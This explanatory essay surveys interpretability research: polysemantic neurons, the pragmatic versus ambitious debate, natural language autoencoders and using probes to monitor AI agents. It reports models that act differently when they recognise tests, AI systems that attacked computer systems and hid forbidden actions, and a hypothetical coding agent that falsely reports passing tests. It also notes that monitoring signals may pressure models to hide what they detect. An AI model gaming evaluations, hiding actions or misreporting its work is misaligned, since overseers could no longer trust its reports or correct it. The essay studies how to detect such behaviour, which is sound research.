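Some people at OpenAI greeted the essay as a historic moment. Interpretability researchers were mostly less enthusiastic. Mowshowitz quotes one observer as saying that they, including Leo Gao, called the post fine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, responded with a parable and did not accept the essay's conclusions. Mowshowitz had the impression that Yudkowsky became only slightly less pessimistic.

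Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Cammarata holds that the exact count matters little compared with why things share a neuron. This is a fair answer about the 90% figure, but it makes the whole case depend on whether the meanings are related.

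Nanda also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone, yet contribute to a plan to take over the world when active with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, so nobody can check them all by hand. Cammarata expects size to help, because each explained neuron constrains what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword. Both could be true, because the constraints help with combinations that the model uses regularly, while a dangerous combination might occur only on unusual inputs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) similarly argues that it matters which texts researchers use to interpret the neurons, because one reason for studying these models is that they can behave in new ways in unexpected situations.

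Chris Potts, who prefers behavioural testing, called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. *Media Monitor* (2026), which takes this from a report in *MIT Technology Review*, also gives an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. The companion paper partly answers Potts, since it puts the descriptions through tests they could have failed. Hilton's figure could be compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because researchers could label 90% of the parts and still understand very little of what the parts do together. Knowing that a head in GPT-2 Small copies names did not explain why it attended to "Anna", and a neuron's label leaves the same kind of gap.

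### Is "related" strict enough to fail?

Almost any two things are related somehow. *The Beauty of Something Grown* imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which Italy produces. The example is meant to be encouraging, but it should also worry anyone who wants to test the theory, because a clever enough reader could probably have found a link for a random list. Tigges and colleagues describe a real neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. The two words look alike, and Colorado has tornadoes, so a defender of recursive generalization could choose either link after seeing the result.

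Chains of related meanings make this even easier. If every meaning has 20 close relatives, two steps can lead to as many as 400 meanings and four steps to 160,000. "Iy" and "do it yourself" are two steps apart. A theory that allows chains of any length would fit every neuron, so the pattern it proposes is not stringent enough to earn credit.

Some of Cammarata's cases avoid this problem. The V-shape reading predicts which new pictures should activate the neuron and which should not. In a frontier language model, he found a neuron that responded to "pr", to strings of characters in web addresses and to some Bengali, and he thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the strings, he found that they were "pr" words. Decoding follows fixed rules, so he could not have adjusted it to get the answer he wanted.

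For the general claim, researchers could measure how easily people find links. They would take pairs of meanings from real neurons, mix in pairs that combine meanings from different neurons, and ask judges who don't know which is which to decide whether each pair is related. Suppose the judges accept 90% of the real pairs and 60% of the shuffled ones. If a fraction $q$ of the real pairs are truly related and the judges accept all of those, while the rest are no better than shuffled pairs, then

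$$0.9=q+0.6\,(1-q),\qquad q=0.75$$

If the judges accepted 85% of the shuffled pairs, $q$ would be only a third, although the headline figure would still be 90%.

Even a high $q$ would not show how a neuron acquired its related meanings, since the neuron could have learned them together rather than developing one from another. To test this, researchers could pause training partway, list the meanings each neuron already has, and write down which new meanings they expect to develop from those and which would count as unrelated. They would then resume training and see which appear.

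## Which direction should lead and how complete an explanation must be

Researchers disagree about whether to start from a model's parts or from the whole, and about how much of the model they need to explain. Cammarata's essay revived the hope of reading a network neuron by neuron while large teams were moving away from that goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering in 2025, and Anthropic's team announced a similar change seven weeks after the essay.

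### The argument from complex systems

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue for starting from the whole. They describe AI models as complex systems, where huge numbers of parts interact through weak nonlinear connections and the whole has properties that the parts lack. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Removing an entire layer also tends to leave most of a model's behaviour intact, which suggests to Hendrycks and Hiscott that the organization matters more than any one component.

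They also argue from size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, whereas a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be more than a billion times smaller than the model. If a paragraph captured the model, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same job.

This argument is convincing for whole models but much weaker against an explanation of one behaviour, because most of the weights may have little to do with that behaviour. For example, a paragraph can describe the main steps of the indirect-object circuit without covering anything GPT-2 Small has stored about football.

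Hendrycks and Hiscott also warn that short explanations leave out exceptions, which are often the dangerous cases. They are right, but the warning applies at least as much to the top-down methods they recommend, because a single direction for honesty is an even shorter summary than a circuit. Hendrycks co-authored *Representation Engineering*, which takes this top-down approach.

The weather comparison has a similar weakness. Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because temperature and pressure summarize them well, and physicists can explain why. Nobody yet knows which quantities play that role in a language model. A direction for honesty is one candidate, but researchers would have to check whether it still predicts behaviour when the underlying details change.

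The strongest part of the case is a series of disappointing results. In 2021 researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used another dataset. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months on one circuit in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and the components they had found did worse after a slight change in the task's format. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

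Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from mechanistic interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". That was too harsh even in May 2025, since Anthropic had already replaced Claude's internal representation of Texas with that of California and made it answer "Sacramento". Top-down methods have failed in the same way. The steering directions for the web agent lost much of their effect when researchers changed the format of its action list.

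### Judging explanations by tasks

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Neel Nanda and colleagues in December 2025, recommends neither direction. The team was disappointed by progress towards complete reverse engineering, including its own. It cites self-repair, the errors that sparse autoencoders still make, and the growing complexity of models that use tools over many steps. The team now chooses a long-term goal for each project, called a *North Star*, and measures progress on a *proxy task* that researchers can attempt with current models. It starts with the simplest methods and develops new ones only when those fail.

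Their main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%. The rate dropped because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognized one. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for this *evaluation awareness* from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them.

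The DeepMind team points out that the researchers understood very little of what was happening inside Sonnet, and that this was enough to show that the 0% could not be trusted. It is harder to establish whether 8% is the model's rate when it does not suspect a test, because disrupting the activations could also cause bad behaviour. Random directions of the same length are a useful comparison. If they also raised the rate to 8%, the chosen direction would deserve no credit for explaining the original result.

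The team's experience with sparse autoencoders is the best argument for proxy tasks. The team worked on them for much of 2024 and improved the usual scores for reconstruction and sparsity, but could not tell how much a somewhat lower error mattered. It learned more by making predictions that could fail. For example, the team expected a probe built on a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but the probe mostly did not. Autoencoders turned out to be more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

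Success on a proxy task can also be misleading. A lie detector that recognizes only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score and still miss real deception. The DeepMind team therefore wants researchers to keep checking whether success on the task still means progress towards the goal. A proxy task can test understanding, as when one group trains a hidden goal into a model and another tries to discover it. The programme thus leaves more room for explanation than its name suggests, although it does not count a reconstruction score as a benefit in itself.

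### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, and together they can add up to a wrong picture. A debugger, which lets a programmer inspect the running program directly, often reveals several false assumptions at once. Similarly, two explanations of a model's behaviour may be almost impossible to tell apart from outside, for instance when the question is whether the model is scheming.

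He also argues that people who don't know why a fix works can't know when it will stop working in future models. In the Sonnet example, someone who knew how the model recognizes tests could say which changes in training would make the direction useless.

Gao argues that progress in ambitious research can be measured. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from their explanations, or apply causal scrubbing, and see how much performance drops. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so he proposes starting with weaker tests and working towards stronger ones.

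As evidence of progress, he compares the indirect-object circuit with newer circuits from his own team. The old circuit has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. The new circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also pass a somewhat harder ablation test, which uses averages over all the training text instead of over sentences from the task.

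But the new circuits come from models that the team trained from scratch to have sparse connections. Gao acknowledges that this complicates the comparison, and guesses that researchers could extend the method to existing models. Until they do, the result is evidence that some networks can have very simple circuits, but it doesn't explain how GPT-2 Small chooses "Anna". Randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models are also much harder to interpret than those in the circuits.

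A commenter under the essay raised a more basic difficulty with full understanding. It might mean that a person can answer any question about the model, given enough time. But to be certain of an answer, the person has to know that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes it false, and that requires all the model's detail. The commenter thought that without the demand for certainty, the goal would be close to pragmatic interpretability. This is a good objection to full understanding as the final goal, but it does not affect the claim that a circuit can give more durable knowledge than a steering direction.

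*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both essays, agrees with the pragmatic side that research must be grounded in actual behaviour and data, but argues that each programme lacks something important. The two programmes are similar in that Gao's tests are also tasks that an explanation can fail. They differ mainly in how long they allow for research to produce a practical benefit.

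### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long been the best-known supporter of the ambitious programme, and its attribution graphs came out of that effort. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce.

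The team's other reasons come from the models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading what a model writes may therefore reveal less and less of what it does. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigations of these incidents often depend on what was going on inside the model when it acted.

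The team, which has unusually good access to the most capable models, judged that partial explanations would be more useful over the next year and a half. That is a reason to give less weight to completeness as a condition for usefulness. The decision was about priorities and does not show that a complete account is impossible. The team still does basic research, including work that describes models at several levels of abstraction.

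### Turning activations into text

Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text is proving more tractable, and that such tools now form the basis of monitors Anthropic runs on models in use. One of these methods is the *natural language autoencoder*, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* turns an activation vector $h$ into a written description, and the *reconstructor* tries to recover the vector from the description alone:

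$$h\ \xrightarrow{\ \text{verbalizer}\ }\ \text{text}\ \xrightarrow{\ \text{reconstructor}\ }\ \hat h$$

Training reduces the difference between $h$ and $\hat h$. The text consists of discrete words, so the error cannot pass back through it as smoothly as through an ordinary layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions that lead to good reconstructions more likely.

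Nothing in this procedure explicitly rewards true or even readable descriptions. Suppose an agent's activations have two states, one for "the tests passed" and one for "the tests failed". If the verbalizer swapped the two phrases and the reconstructor learned the swap, the reconstructions would be perfect even though every description was false. Starting from models already trained on English makes such a code less likely. Smaller errors could persist more easily, because an invented detail doesn't worsen the reconstruction if the reconstructor doesn't use it.

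The checks therefore have to come from outside the training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that in three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training, for instance by including a user's occupation when the text implied it. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested but its answers did not mention this. The researchers supported these findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt. AI agents that used the descriptions also beat the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, sometimes without seeing the data that made it misaligned.

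These results justify using the method to look for problems, but they don't establish that any particular sentence it produces is right. Yogesh warns in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that a verbalizer can hallucinate the thoughts someone wants to monitor. A model's written reasoning has a similar problem, and *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) concludes from research on such reasoning that model-written explanations need deeper mechanistic checks.

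The *Jacobian lens* leaves less room for invention because it produces a list of tokens rather than a connected story. A Jacobian is a matrix of how much a slight change in each earlier number in a network changes each later number. The lens averages many of these matrices into one linear map per layer and uses it to read out the concepts represented in that layer.

Some token positions make the average very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, therefore sort activations into clusters, fit a Jacobian $J_k$ to each, and combine them with learned weights:

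$$J=\sum_k w_kJ_k$$

In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The new version was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though these results are preliminary. It also filters out spurious tokens afterwards, so a tidy list is partly due to the filter.

A fluent readout that nobody has tested deserves credit as a hypothesis. Like an automatic feature label, it is correlational evidence, the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder, and its fluency does not make it stronger. A simple first check is to give another language model the same transcript without the activations and ask it to guess the description. If it guesses equally well, the readout has added nothing. A stronger test is to edit the description from "the tests failed" to "the tests passed", reconstruct an activation vector from each version, and add the difference between them to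 the model's activations. If the model's report then changes as expected, the readout has identified something the model can use. Researchers would still have to rule out the possibility that the edit activated a dormant pathway.

### Combining the directions

One case shows why neither direction is enough alone. A coding agent has to fix a bug and run the tests. The test command fails because a file is missing, but the agent reports that it has fixed the bug and that all tests pass. There are at least three possible explanations:

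- The error message was buried in a long log and had no effect on the report.
- The activations registered the failure, but training had rewarded reports of success.
- Reports of a finished fix usually say that the tests passed, and the model produced the usual ending.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* treats the two directions as complementary. Top-down methods can miss anything the researcher did not think to look for, while bottom-up methods can uncover structure without showing what it means for the behaviour. If someone who suspects concealment trains a probe for "the tests failed" and it works, that does not settle the matter, because the probe could also work if the third explanation were right and the model never used that information.

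*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams et al., 2025) draws on the philosopher William Bechtel's advice to look down, around and up. Looking down means finding the features that respond to the error message and the heads that carry this information forward. Looking around means asking how these parts interact with whatever favours the usual ending. Looking up means examining the system that the model belongs to. If the software around the agent cuts off long logs before the model receives them, for example, studying the network alone would not reveal the cause.

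*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He et al., 2024) organizes research by Marr's levels, so that findings at one level can constrain explanations at another. If false reports become more common as logs get longer, an explanation of the agent's algorithm has to account for the effect of length, which the reward for success does not explain by itself. Lower-level findings can also constrain higher-level explanations. If interventions revealed no route from the error message to the report, the second explanation would be doubtful, however well it fitted the behaviour.

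It therefore makes sense to start with behaviour, because it determines what needs explaining. Bottom-up work is most valuable when every explanation the researcher is considering might be wrong. Once the behaviour has been chosen, which direction leads matters less than whether the experiments can distinguish between the remaining explanations.

### How much explanation is enough

#### To predict a recurrence

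Prediction needs a pattern that holds in new cases. Suppose the agent makes a false report in 40 of 100 tasks with long logs and 5 of 100 with short ones. A manager can predict where the problem will recur without knowing anything about features or heads.

It is difficult to predict behaviour in real use from tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests for whether models conceal or misrepresent obstacles to finishing a task. In a separate study, OpenAI found that models which often reason about what a test is measuring respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. A behavioural test can therefore rank two models correctly but give the wrong rate of a behaviour for both. Knowing why the agent makes false reports would help to predict which changes in its surroundings will alter how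 often it does so.

#### To monitor for it

A monitor needs a signal that is available in each run and correlates with false reports, whether or not it causes them. Suppose 200 of 10,000 reports are false, and a probe catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It raises 180 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so about 65% of its alarms are right. The probe could be very useful if a person or a program can check the 278 flagged reports.

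The explanation still affects what the monitor misses. A monitor that detects whether the activations registered a failure will not catch an agent whose software cut off the log. Another commenter on Gao's essay argues that using an interpretability signal pressures models to hide what it detects, particularly if developers train directly against it. Lindsey does not consider Anthropic's text-based tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

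#### To repair it

To repair a fault, researchers need a cause they can change. They could move the error message to the end of the log and run the same tasks again. If false reports on long logs fall from 40 to 5 in 100, the message's position explains most of the problem, and moving it is also the fix. If the rate doesn't change, they could retrain the agent with a reward for reporting failures accurately.

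Neither repair needs a full circuit, but both need tests on new tasks and a check for side effects. The check is needed because a repair could eliminate false claims of success by making the agent report failure every time. The remaining 5 in 100 may have another cause, but the repair can be worthwhile without explaining it.

#### To assure that no other cause exists

Assurance is a claim about every possible cause, and no number of examples can show that only a buried message produces false reports.

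Testing can limit how common the remaining failures are. If each task independently has a probability $p$ of producing a false report, the chance of seeing none in $n$ tasks is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 tasks without a false report, a false-report rate of 0.1% is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level. Over a million tasks, that rate would mean 1,000 false reports. The calculation assumes that future tasks resemble the tested ones, so it doesn't cover a mechanism that operates only when, say, a user mentions a deadline in a language nobody tested. OpenAI accepts that it cannot put a model in every situation the model might encounter.

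An explanation of the model's internals could in principle do better, and Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that he hoped interpretability could bound the range of possible errors. For this agent, the explanation would have to cover every route by which "all tests pass" can get into a report, including backup routes that are normally inactive. It would also have to bound the effect of everything left unexplained. A high average score would not be enough, because the false reports could be the part it leaves unexplained.

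Explaining many kinds of task separately is also not enough. A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay asked whether each small region of the data might have its own valid explanation even though no single explanation holds for all of them. Such explanations would give assurance only if somebody could also show that the regions cover every input the agent may receive. This is why Kästner and Crook want an account of how the whole system works, and why the commenter who objected to full understanding thinks nobody will get one.

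For a report about tests, a program outside the model can provide a simpler check by running the tests and rejecting the report if they fail. The assurance then depends on that program, and the agent's internal reasons for a false report matter much less. This works only for claims a program can check. If the agent reports that it read a contract carefully and found nothing unusual, there may be no such program, and a nearly complete explanation would be far more useful.
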